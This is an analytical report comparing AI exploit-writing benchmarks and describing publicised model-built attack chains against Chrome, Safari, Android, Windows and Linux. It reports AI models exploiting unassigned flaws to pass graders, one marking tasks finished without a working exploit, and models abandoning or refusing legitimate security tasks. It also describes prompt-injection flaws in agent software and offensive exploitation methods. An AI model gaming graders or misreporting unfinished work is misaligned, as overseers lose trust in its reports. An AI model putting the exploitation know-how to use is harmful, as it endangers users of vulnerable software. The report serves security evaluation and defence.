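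Bugcrowd, a security company that employs Brumley and sells training environments for these skills to AI developers, announced that GPT-5.5 had bypassed the sandbox for around 50% of the flaws. The paper gives 2 of 41, and the best result on the leaderboard is 10 of 41, or about a quarter. Bugcrowd may have confused bypassing the sandbox with gaining primitives inside it, which GPT-5.5 did on about half the flaws with either Codex or reminders.

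### Later models and the problem of old flaws

Scores on ExploitBench rose quickly after May. LLM Stats, a site that collects test results, lists a self-reported score of 0.78 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Because 100% is the maximum score, ExploitBench can no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger model.

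These numbers can't be compared directly with the May results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that OpenAI's score combines the capabilities shown across five attempts at each flaw, whereas Lee and Brumley allowed three. OpenAI also tested the models without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

A bigger concern is that the flaws are old and public, and a model may have seen published explanations and exploits for many of them in training. Lee and Brumley vary the memory layout, which defeats a copied exploit that contains fixed addresses but doesn't stop a model from recalling how an exploit works. They did see models recalling general techniques, which they compare to a human researcher's background knowledge. Bugcrowd cites a flaw with no public exploit as evidence that Mythos Preview does more than recall,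 but on the leaderboard the model gained only engine-level primitives on that flaw. The unusually reliable exploit that Lee had thought too complicated is better evidence, since nobody had published that technique for the flaw.

Memory clearly affected the outcome in one of OpenAI's runs. Socket reports that Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that flaw to take control. ExploitBench's grader tests whether an exploit has a certain capability but does not check which flaw it came from.

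To reduce the influence of memory, OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws dating from June to August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score on the original version requires code execution on every flaw, so Astra did much worse on the new ones, either because it could not rely on memory or because they were harder. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the original version and 3.4 times Sol's on the new one. Some of that increase may come from the scoring, since the original version gives credit for partial progress and OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of code execution. Nobody has published a score for Mythos Preview on the newer flaws, so it is unclear how many of its 18 successes depended on memory.

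### ExploitGym's wider range of targets

ExploitGym has 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries from 161 projects, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggers the crash, but by default it does not get the fix. An ExploitBench model gets the fix but has to produce the crash itself.

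The model has two hours and one attempt. Each target holds a secret value that the model can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. When a model obtains the value, another AI model reads the record of the run and decides whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 runs. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on every run, while Claude Opus 4.6 made two errors, both times accepting an exploit that used an unrelated flaw.

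With the defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%), with 91 in common. GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and no other model exploited more than 15. GPT-5.5 led in the kernel, with 22 exploits to Mythos Preview's 12, and no other model had more than one. Kernel flaws are hard to exploit because many processes share the same memory, success may depend on exact timing, and a failed attempt reveals little about what went wrong.

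The models were tested under slightly different conditions. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself, and only the Claude judge scored those runs, so a few of the 157 may have used the wrong flaw. Cheng and colleagues write that every model got the same prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a lead of 37.

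The time limit probably hurt Mythos Preview's results. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, it kept producing new exploits well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 had almost all of its successes within the first thirty minutes.

Some low scores reflect tasks that a model abandoned or refused. Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67. Wang and colleagues found that it often classified a flaw as not exploitable and ended the run. Dullien's history of flaws that experts wrongly dismissed suggests that such judgements deserve little trust, whether from people or models. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

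All of these runs used special access that removed the developers' safety filters. With OpenAI's filters on, GPT-5.5 could not take any action in 88% of tasks and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The scores therefore measure what the models can do without filters, and ordinary customers would get much less from the models.

Later models score higher on ExploitGym, but none is close to the maximum. OpenAI reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, again without production safeguards. A comparison table from noze lists 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5.

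### How much the defences stopped

Wang and colleagues then turned the standard defences on and repeated every task that a model had solved. Ordinary programs had address randomisation and stack canaries. V8 had address randomisation and the heap sandbox. The kernel had its own form of address randomisation and a restriction on which parts of the kernel an unprivileged program can reach. Each entry in the table gives the number of exploits with the defences off and on, in that order.

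| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

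Weaker models lost a larger share of their exploits. Mythos Preview lost 71%, GPT-5.5 lost 83%, GPT-5.4 lost 94%, and the other four lost all 38 of theirs. Mythos Preview had 1.3 times as many exploits as GPT-5.5 before these losses and 2.1 times as many after. Cheng and colleagues write that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely develop exploits even with most defences disabled, and the results for Opus 4.6, which came out that month, are consistent with this.

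The defences may not be responsible for the entire drop, because a second attempt can fail even when nothing has changed. On the V8 flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit in ExploitBench, it typically succeeded in two of its three runs. At that rate, chance alone would remove about a third of its exploits here, which is still less than half of what it lost. Chance can also turn a failure into a success, but Wang and colleagues did not repeat tasks that a model had failed with the defences off, so they might have missed a few successes.

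One run by GPT-5.4 shows what the defences can prevent. The five-line proof of concept crashed only the debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error message in the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out that V8's compiler was treating an object as text without checking that it was, and found another way to trigger the mistake that also affected the normal version. With the defences off, it used the flaw to read nearby memory, then memory throughout the process, and finally to take control. With them on, it understood the same flaw equally well but failed, because it could not work out the addresses it needed and the sandbox blocked the objects it had forged.

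The exploits that still worked often relied on known weaknesses in the defences. For example, models escaped the V8 sandbox using routes that people had already documented. A defence with a published weakness may therefore offer less protection than its designers expect against a model that has read about that weakness.

### When a model exploits a different flaw

ExploitGym's main count excludes successful attacks that didn't use the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview obtained the secret value on 226 tasks, including 69 without using the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 obtained it on 210, including 90 through another flaw. If every successful attack counts, Mythos Preview's lead shrinks from 31% to 8%.

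In most of these cases, the model was studying the assigned flaw when it noticed a more useful one nearby. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was not exploitable and searched the program for another. It read the source code or, in a few runs, fed the program many varied inputs to see what failed. Finding and exploiting a flaw then became a single task, and the model could choose a flaw that suited its abilities.

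Wang and colleagues exclude these attacks for good reasons. A comparison between models is fair only if they all attempt the same flaw, and a defender may want to know how dangerous one particular flaw is. The programs are also old versions, so a model may have memorized some of their other flaws during training. But an attacker would not care which flaw worked, so 226 and 210 are the more relevant numbers for judging whether a model can break into an old, poorly protected program.

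### Why the two tests give different distances

Both tests include V8, so the effect of the defences can be separated from the effect of the software. In ExploitGym, with V8's defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 38 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 27. With the defences on, the counts were 17 and 3. These are much closer to ExploitBench's 18 and 0, even though Wang and colleagues chose different flaws and scored results differently.

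With the sandbox off, a model can turn a primitive inside V8 into control without first having to escape. Lee and Brumley therefore regard an ExploitGym success in V8 with the defences off as roughly equal to their engine-level tier. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 35 to 13 at that tier, but GPT-5.5 ran there without Codex, which it used throughout ExploitGym. It reached 20 with Codex, and 32 with Codex and reminders. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview led by 38 to 27, and GPT-5.5's 27 falls between those two scores. The two tests therefore give largely similar results for the models once the defences and tools are similar.

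The mix of software also matters. V8 accounts for only a fifth of ExploitGym, and GPT-5.5's lead on kernel flaws narrows the overall gap there. ExploitBench has no kernel flaws. Mythos Preview also had a time limit in ExploitGym, while in ExploitBench it had no time limit on any of its 300 turns.

Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the flaws in ExploitBench with every defence on, but only 21% of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym, even though the defences were off. The choice of flaws probably explains most of this difference. Cheng and colleagues report that ExploitBench's flaws came from a list that tracks V8 exploits, so many were already known to be exploitable. Many of ExploitGym's came from automatic testing, which records crashes whether or not they could lead to an attack. Wang and colleagues do not know how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, but at least 239 are, because the models together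 exploited that many across all their runs, including the six-hour ones. A low conversion rate on ExploitGym is therefore partly due to the flaws themselves, as it was for Mayhem.

ExploitGym's main results are probably the better guide for software with few defences, such as an old program on a neglected server. The two strongest models of May 2026 were fairly close in those results. ExploitBench is more realistic for a modern browser, and it showed a wide gap between the two models. Neither test covers websites or other web applications. Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that the V8 results might not apply to those, because exploiting them is a different kind of work.

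## Chaining flaws and attacking a real target

A model that runs its own code in V8 earns full marks on ExploitBench. In a real copy of Chrome, that code would still be confined to the renderer, the process that draws a web page. To reach the user's files and other programs, an attacker must also escape the sandbox around that process. Each of Chrome's barriers has different code and different weaknesses, so getting through all of them usually takes a chain of flaws.

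### How the odds multiply

A chain works only if every link works, so its chance of success is a product:

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that the first link works, p₂ is the chance that the second works once the first has, and so on. Mythos Preview's success rates at the four main steps of ExploitBench, from triggering a flaw to running its own code, multiply to 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.86 ≈ 0.44, or 18 of 41 flaws.

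Multiplying success rates across links also widens the gap between models. Suppose a stronger model gets each link to work 90% of the time and a weaker one 60%. The stronger model succeeds 1.5 times as often on a single link, but about five times as often on a chain of four (66% versus 13%). The weaker model can therefore fall far behind on a whole attack even if it is close on the first step and has no particular trouble with any one link.

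The formula applies once when an attacker builds a chain and again each time they use it. They build it on their own copy of the software, where a failed attempt wastes only time and money, so they can keep trying until each link works. When they use it, a finished chain of four links that each work 90% of the time will work only about two-thirds of the time, and a failure on the victim's computer may crash the browser and reveal the attack.

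### Four flaws through Chrome

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic published five attacks that an unreleased Claude model had built against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The Chrome attack is the clearest example of a chain. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali* and Mynavi News both describe its four flaws in order:

| Flaw | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|
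| Memory error in V8 | The ability to corrupt memory inside the V8 sandbox |
| Weakness in the V8 sandbox | A way out of that sandbox and past address randomisation, and then control of the page process |
| Timing error in CacheStorage, which stores web content | A view of memory in the main browser process, which has more privileges |
| Memory error in FedCM, which handles sign-in through other sites | Code running outside the browser's sandbox |

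The attacker uses the first two flaws to take over the page process and the other two to escape from it. The third does no damage by itself, but it reveals the memory layout of the main process, which has its own. The fourth is of little use without knowing that layout.

Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that, in the demonstration, loading a web page in a standard copy of Chrome on a Mac opened the Calculator app with no further action by the user. Researchers like to open Calculator because it is harmless, but an attacker who can start it can probably start a harmful program too. The best public models of May 2026 mostly stopped at the second of these four steps.

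### What one fix removes

Anthropic's Chrome work provides numbers for testing the common claim that fixing one flaw breaks a chain. Kumari reports that Anthropic said Google had assigned 62 catalogue numbers to the flaws and had patched them all as of Chrome 156. Of these, 21 could help an attacker take over the page process and 13 could help an attacker escape the sandbox.

If a full attack needs one flaw from each group, there are at most 21 × 13 = 273 possible pairs. The table shows how many remain after different sets of fixes.

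| Flaws fixed | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| One page-process flaw | 13 | 260 |
| One sandbox escape | 21 | 252 |
| Ten page-process flaws | 130 | 143 |
| Twelve sandbox escapes | 252 | 21 |
| All thirteen sandbox escapes | 273 | 0 |

Fixing one page-process flaw breaks every chain that uses it, but an attacker who knows the other 20 can substitute one of them. Defenders therefore gain the most by fixing every flaw in one stage. Fixing all 13 escapes removes every pair, and so does fixing all 21 page-process flaws, though that takes more work. If even one escape remains, up to 21 pairs remain.

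The true number of working pairs is probably well below 273. Anthropic's own chain needed two flaws for each half, so some of the 34 flaws may be useless on their own. Some page-process flaws may give an attacker too little control to start a particular escape, and some flaws may exist only on one operating system. Google may also have fixed some of them before others entered the code, in which case no single version of Chrome contained all 34. But the count covers only the flaws on Anthropic's list, and other people may know of more.

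Replacing the first link can also mean reworking the later ones, because each link leaves memory in a certain state for the next. A model that builds exploits easily can make those changes quickly, while a weaker model, or a person with a single purchased exploit, may have to give up once one flaw is fixed. The saying therefore applies more to weak attackers than to strong ones.

Having many flaws to choose from can also partly make up for a lack of skill. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of making any given flaw work, and that these chances are independent. With one page-process flaw and one escape, it completes the attack 1% of the time. With all 21 page-process flaws and all 13 escapes, it has an 89% chance of making at least one page-process flaw work and a 75% chance of making at least one escape work, so it completes the attack 66% of the time. Real chances are not independent, since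 a model that can't manage one escape will probably struggle with the other twelve, so the true benefit is smaller.

Models can produce such substitutes in large numbers. IlSoftware.it reports that Anthropic found many more flaws when it used more computing power and gave several agents different goals. After confirming a flaw, the company also searched automatically for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

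### Attacks on Safari, Android and Windows

The Safari attack bypassed the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data, without running the attacker's own code. According to IlSoftware.it, the model started with a memory error in Safari's JavaScript engine, got around a defence that keeps different kinds of data in separate regions, and gained enough access to change the values that control the policy. Another flaw gave it access to stored history and cookies. A hostile page could then read the user's email or bank pages if the user was logged in. Dullien's toy server leaked its secret in a similar way, while its instructions still ran in their normal order.

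The Android attack requires physical access to the locked phone and a USB connection. The model combined weaknesses in the feature that copies data between devices to get past checks on transfers from a locked phone, which devices may connect, a six-digit confirmation code, and sending the contents of files. On a Pixel 9, this gave access to photos and other data without unlocking the phone. As described, these steps bypass checks and don't corrupt memory, so address randomisation would not have prevented the attack.

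*Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) counts the Windows attack as a chain, but the other accounts describe a single flaw that crashes a server. Mynavi News notes that the attack doesn't run code or steal data. Crashing a server can still be serious. The owner of the photo viewer can reopen it after a crash, but an attacker can keep a server offline by repeatedly sending the same few packets.

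The Windows work is more notable for how the model found the flaw without source code. According to IlSoftware.it, Anthropic gave it compiled Windows files and tools such as Ghidra, which helps reconstruct readable code from a compiled program. The model wrote its own version of the component in C and checked its conclusions against the original. IT之家's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战* reports that Microsoft released the fix in April 2026, so at least this flaw had been fixed for about six months when Anthropic described the attack.

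### Reliability and the Linux attack

An exploit's reliability is the share of attempts in which it works on a given target. ExploitBench's repeated runs set a high standard for reliability, but how much an attacker needs depends on what happens when an attempt fails. The Linux attack shows that an exploit can fail very often and still be dangerous.

Without a password or any action by a user, the attack lets a stranger on the network run commands as root, the account with full control of the machine. It relies on a single flaw, CVE-2026-98432. According to LWN's *Remote code execution on Linux systems with multipath TCP*, one part of the kernel can release memory while another part is still using it. This happens only if two operations overlap at the wrong moment, which is called a race condition.

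The exploit uses this flaw twice. First, it makes the kernel send back more memory than it should, which with luck includes an address that defeats address randomisation. Then it changes an address stored in the kernel so that the kernel later runs the attacker's command. Because both steps depend on the same flaw, the kernel developers could break both with one fix. Substituting another flaw, as in the Chrome chain, would work here only if someone found an equally useful one in the kernel.

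An attacker on the network can't control the timing exactly, so many attempts fail. IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Lücke* reports that losing the race only breaks the connection, and the attacker can retry as often as they like. In Anthropic's demonstration, getting the address took 48 minutes and the rest of the attack took five more. IlSoftware.it describes the 48 minutes as an average, while other reports give it as the time for one demonstration.

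Because failed attempts do so little harm, the attacker can keep retrying, and a low success rate mostly means a longer wait. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative p of one in 1,000, that chance is 0.3% for three attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. If every failure crashed the server, an administrator would probably notice after a few attempts, and the attacker's chance of success would stay near 0.3%.

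Linux suppliers disagreed about how much the timing problem protects users. CNews' *В ядре Linux найдена крайне опасная «дыра» 10-летней давности* (2026) reports severity scores of 5.9 out of 10 from Red Hat, 7 from Amazon, 8.1 from Oracle and 9.8 from both Ubuntu and the kernel's developers. Red Hat, Amazon and Oracle thought the flaw was hard to exploit in a real attack, and the other two did not. Red Hat's lower score partly reflected the difficulty of winning the race, which is a good reason to expect any one attempt to fail but a weaker reason to expect the whole attack to fail. IT-Administrator later reported that Red Hat called the flaw critical in its advisory.

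Anthropic's exploit may also be unusually well made. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432*, a guide for system administrators, says an attack will most likely corrupt memory or cause an immediate crash. Losing the race is harmless, but an attacker who wins it without careful preparation may bring down the server. A less capable model might therefore find the same flaw but only be able to crash machines with it.

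### What outsiders have confirmed

The software makers' records support Anthropic's claim that many of these flaws were real. Chrome 156 came out on 20 October, and IlSoftware.it reports that the release notes list flaws credited to Anthropic researchers with Claude's assistance. Mynavi News reports that Apple gave a similar credit for the main Safari flaw. Red Hat and Ubuntu both treat the Linux flaw as real, and LWN describes both the leaked memory and the chance to overwrite more.

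Two details are harder to match with public records. Mynavi News reports that The Hacker News, a security news site, could not find a public record of the Android fix, although Anthropic says Google made it. Anthropic also placed the Windows flaw in code that handles QUIC, a network protocol, while the public entry names a different component, HTTP.sys. The two accounts would be compatible if HTTP.sys mishandles QUIC traffic, as IlSoftware.it describes.

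A patched flaw doesn't prove that an exploit works as its builder describes. Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432* says that the Linux exploit is unreleased and that no other was known. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* points out that the results come from Anthropic alone, that the model is not public, and that nobody has documented repeating the work independently. The only evidence for how well the exploits work, including the 53 minutes for Linux, is therefore Anthropic's own account. The five successes also don't show how often the model succeeds, which would require knowing how many other flaws or targets it attempted.

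The amount of human help is the least clear part. IT之家 reports Anthropic's claim that Claude found the flaws and wrote the exploits by itself after an initial prompt from researchers. TuttoTech's *Anthropic* (2026) says the model built the Chrome chain after some initial guidance, and that Anthropic did not name the model or describe every stage in detail. A prompt to "attack Chrome" gives much less help than one that names a component and suggests what to look for. In the Windows case, people had at least chosen which files to supply.

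Human help can also come before the run. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes cases in which Mythos Preview turned flaws into exploits "without any human intervention", but it did so inside scaffolds that the team's researchers had built. A scaffold is software that divides up a model's work, gives it tools and controls what it does next. An expert who writes one has contributed skill even if they do nothing during the run. On the same page, the team claims that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on remote machines and had a complete exploit the next morning. Those engineers worked at the company that made the model, so outsiders might find the task harder.

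According to Mynavi News, Anthropic's October report concluded that anyone could now develop exploits like these without human intervention. The five attacks can't establish that, because the public can't use the model that built them. A better test would give released models and ordinary instructions to people outside the company, and record every time a person intervened.

### Adapting an exploit to another server

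An exploit's portability is the range of targets on which it works without major changes. The Linux exploit works on only some of the machines that have the flaw. It needs a server running a program that accepts connections over Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network paths. Red Hat told administrators that machines without Multipath TCP are also vulnerable, but attacking those would require a different exploit. The Linux exploit may still work on more servers than their owners expect because, as LWN notes, programs written in recent versions of the Go language accept Multipath TCP connections by default.

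In October 2026, the security firm Hacktron tested whether five AI models could adapt a working exploit from one server setup to another. It gave them all the same exploit, php2shell, which relies on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Ryan Austin of the firm Calif had found the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, and a detailed explanation was already public.

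The new target ran MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. It used the same kind of web server as the original setup, but another program, Caddy, received visitors' requests and passed them to that server. Each model had its own isolated copy of the target and could reach it only through web requests. To succeed, the model had to retrieve a secret file.

A model in this position can't read the server's memory or attach a debugger. It has to work out from the server's replies which build of PHP is running, how Caddy distributes requests and where things are in memory. The supplied exploit relies on assumptions about all of these, any of which may be wrong on the new target.

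| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Succeeded | 3h 28m | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded | 6h 10m | $131 |
| GLM 5.3 | Failed | over 20h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed | over 20h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Failed | over 18h | $120 |

The three that failed are open-weight models. GLM 5.3 came closest, with an exploit that ran code in a local setup but not on the remote target. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never got the server to leak part of its memory, which was the first step. Kimi K3.1 Pro's run cost more than Mythos 5.1's and read more than 13 times as much text, so a small budget doesn't explain its failure. For about the price of one Mythos 5.1 run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could have been run 24 times, and nobody knows whether any of those runs would have succeeded.

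This is weak evidence for a general gap. Hacktron tested one target and apparently ran each model once. If all five models were equally able and exactly two succeeded by luck, there would be a one in ten chance that those two were Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between their times could easily be chance too. Hacktron also has a commercial interest, since its business is AI security. Its work had already led it to believe that open-weight models were of little use for difficult exploits. Its scoring left little room for bias, though, because a model either retrieved the file or didn't. The pattern also fits ExploitBench, where the open-weight models rarely gained even a first primitive.

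Hacktron suggests this gap may be one reason criminals had made little use of php2shell by late October. The test supports the narrower claim that a public explanation and a working exploit were not enough for three open-weight models to attack one somewhat different server.

A second, uncontrolled trial shows that conditions on a live server can keep even a strong model from completing an exploit. Someone had put a Bitcoin key on a vulnerable server with an unusual setup and challenged the public to take it. Hacktron asked Mythos to adapt its existing exploits, and in under two hours the model had one that worked from start to finish on a nearly identical local copy. On the real server, so many other people were trying the same thing that PHP kept crashing. Mythos wrote a script that prepared its requests in advance and sent the last piece as soon as PHP came back. It got another memory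 leak from the server that evening, but PHP crashed again before the exploit could finish.

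## Flaws that take little work to exploit

The PHP exploit that Hacktron used must determine a server's memory layout before it can take control. Many other attacks don't involve memory. The attacker sends a request that the program should refuse, and the program carries it out. ExploitBench and most of ExploitGym cover memory errors, so the wide gaps between models on those tests may not apply to these simpler flaws.

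### Why one request can be enough

Lunary, a web platform for people who build AI applications, once had a flaw that let one user delete another user's project, because the server did not check who owned a project before deleting it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses this flaw as its main example. The exploit logs in and sends one deletion request, and the repair adds one condition to one line of code.

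In Dullien's terms, the server's ordinary delete operation already does what the attacker wants, so the attacker has almost nothing left to program and doesn't need a primitive or a memory address. The attack takes only one request, but it requires the identifier of the victim's project, and Zhang and colleagues note that getting it would normally take another flaw.

Command injection can be just as direct. A program builds an operating-system command partly from a user's text, and the user includes a command of their own. Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out according to their code, can also have errors that are easy to exploit. Xiao, Killian and colleagues describe a contract with a public function for estimating rewards. Its developers forgot the keyword that makes a function read-only, so every call credited the caller with extra tokens.

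Such a flaw can still be hard to find because nothing looks broken. The program doesn't crash, so random testing would probably miss the problem. A reviewer has to know who should be allowed to do what, and that may not be clear from the code.

### Web flaws in BountyBench

Zhang and colleagues built BountyBench from 40 flaws in 25 open-source projects. Each flaw came from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, and the awards ranged from $10 to $30,485. Fourteen of the flaws, the largest group, are broken access controls like Lunary's.

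BountyBench scores three tasks separately. In Detect, an agent gets the source code and a running copy of the software and must find a flaw and write an exploit for it. In Exploit, it also gets a description of the flaw and details such as the victim's project identifier. In Patch, it must repair a described flaw without breaking anything else. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task. In the table, "Basic agent" means a simple program that lets the model run commands. The costs cover all 40 Exploit tasks.

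| Model and tool | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Cost of Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, basic agent | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | $63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $40 |
| GPT-4.1, basic agent | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | $5 |
| o3, Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | $34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, basic agent | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% | $10 |
| o3, basic agent | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% | $196 |
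| DeepSeek-R1, basic agent | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| o4-mini, Codex | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | $15 |

Every agent did far better at exploiting a described flaw than at detecting one, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Detect also requires a working exploit. Dividing an agent's Detect score by its Exploit score gives a rough estimate of how often it found a flaw in the first place. The estimate is about 26% for o3 in Codex and about 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the basic agent. Both are still well below the agents' Exploit scores, although they rest on only five and two successful detections, respectively. These models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better.

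An experiment with hints supports the same conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents the general type of weakness to look for, the total value of the flaws the agents detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705. A label such as "authorization bypass" gives little information about how to write an exploit, so the hint probably helped mostly with the search.

BountyBench's best Exploit score was about twice its worst, and price had little to do with the ranking. In the same basic agent, GPT-4.1 exploited more flaws for $5 than o3 did for $196. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, exploited more than half as many as the top scorer, consistent with Hacktron's remark that open-weight models do well on common web flaws. Safety refusals also lowered some scores, since o3 in Codex refused 14.1% of the time. Every agent scored above zero on Exploit, whereas eight of the nine models in ExploitBench's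 main comparison never got their own code to run. But BountyBench's models all came from one period, and the gap between Haiku 4.5 and Mythos Preview might be larger, even on web flaws.

### Flaws in AI-agent software

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that more cleanly separates finding flaws from exploiting them. The test uses 72 publicly reported flaws from 12 open-source AI-agent projects. Some let an attacker run commands or read files outside a permitted folder. Others let text in a document steer the agent into misusing its tools.

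Liang and colleagues' system, AgentXploit, divides the work between two agents, both using the OpenAI model gpt-5.1-codex. One reads the source code and records possible routes from an attacker's input to a sensitive operation, such as deleting a file. The other tries those routes on the running software. Liang and colleagues tested the system three times in each of three modes.

| Mode | What the system receives | Success |
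|---|---|---|
| Analysis only | Source code, with no chance to run the software | 71.8% |
| Exploit only | A description of the flaw and the running software | 88.0% |
| End to end | Source code and the running software, with no description | 59.3% |

In the first end-to-end run, the system missed 20 of the 72 flaws during analysis. It found the other 52 and exploited 43 of them (83%). Mythos Preview, a newer and stronger model, ran its own code with only about half of the V8 flaws it triggered in ExploitBench.

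One flaw in AutoGPT, an early AI agent, shows why the analysis stage caused most of the failures. Before downloading code from a web address that its language model supplied, AutoGPT added the owner's GitHub username and secret key to the address. It checked that the connection was encrypted but not who would receive the key. To exploit this, an attacker needs to do little more than get the agent to use an address the attacker controls. Finding the flaw requires connecting where the address comes from, what AutoGPT adds to it and where the result goes. When Liang and colleagues ran the same model on this task in ordinary Codex, it opened the file containing the flaw, moved on to some image-generation code and never reported the problem.

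Ordinary Codex succeeded end to end on 38.4% of the flaws, or 46.3% when it could use as many tokens as AgentXploit. In 92 of 216 runs at the smaller token allowance, the model marked the task as finished without a working exploit, and in 88 of those it had tokens left. GPT-5.5 had a similar problem with stopping early on ExploitBench.

In 13 of the 72 flaws, the attacker's text reaches the target agent indirectly, for example through a document it retrieves. Even with a description of the flaw, the system exploited only 71.8% of these, compared with 91.5% of the rest, perhaps because the target did not always act on the planted text.

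The flaws became public between 2023 and 2025, so the model may have seen some of them in training. When Liang and colleagues renamed functions and moved files for 20 of the flaws, the share that the system found fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%. The model therefore probably did not rely on familiar names, but it could still have remembered how a flaw worked. Liang and colleagues used only one model on this benchmark, so their results show which stage is harder but not how much weak and strong models differ.

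### Smart contracts

Attacks on smart contracts avoid much of the uncertainty that made the Linux attack so slow. Every computer on a blockchain gets the same result from the same starting point, so an attacker can test an attack on a private copy and expect it to work the same way on the real contract, as long as nothing changes in between.

Xiao and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. A model has an hour to find a flaw in a simulated copy and write a script that makes a profit from it, so the benchmark scores finding and exploiting together. With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that attackers had robbed after its training data ended.

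The team also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two flaws, including the one in the reward calculator, and wrote exploits worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. If its two successful runs cost about the average, finding and exploiting both flaws cost less than $3, and the rest was spent on contracts where it found nothing to exploit. Four days after the models found the second flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

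In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported an update covering 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Opus 4.7, which never ran its own code in V8, missed at least one. Cheng and colleagues do not give a full count for each model, and dollar totals are a poor substitute. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount taken depended mainly on how much money a contract held, and two contracts accounted for 92% of the value in their original results. A model that misses one contract holding a lot of money can therefore look much weaker than it is.

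Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) got a very different result in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, their response to a benchmark that OpenAI and two blockchain companies had released in February. The benchmark's creators reported that the best agent detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset, and concluded that discovery was the main obstacle. Peng and colleagues tested agents on 22 real thefts that took place after the models' release. Opus 4.6 detected 13 of the 20 flaws for which it received a grade. But when five agents each had six hours per theft to produce a profitable attack, they failed in all 110 cases.

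The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the models, since Opus 4.5 is older than the models Peng and colleagues used for exploitation. SCONE-bench gave each model a million units of the blockchain's currency and a tool for finding the best series of trades. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, agents had to obtain the right tokens themselves. They often failed to combine approvals, trades and flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. Nearly every agent in the detection test spotted six of the 22 flaws, yet none of the five agents tested on exploitation exploited even those. An attacker who understands a contract's flaw may therefore still have much work to do if they also have to finance the theft and route it through several other contracts.

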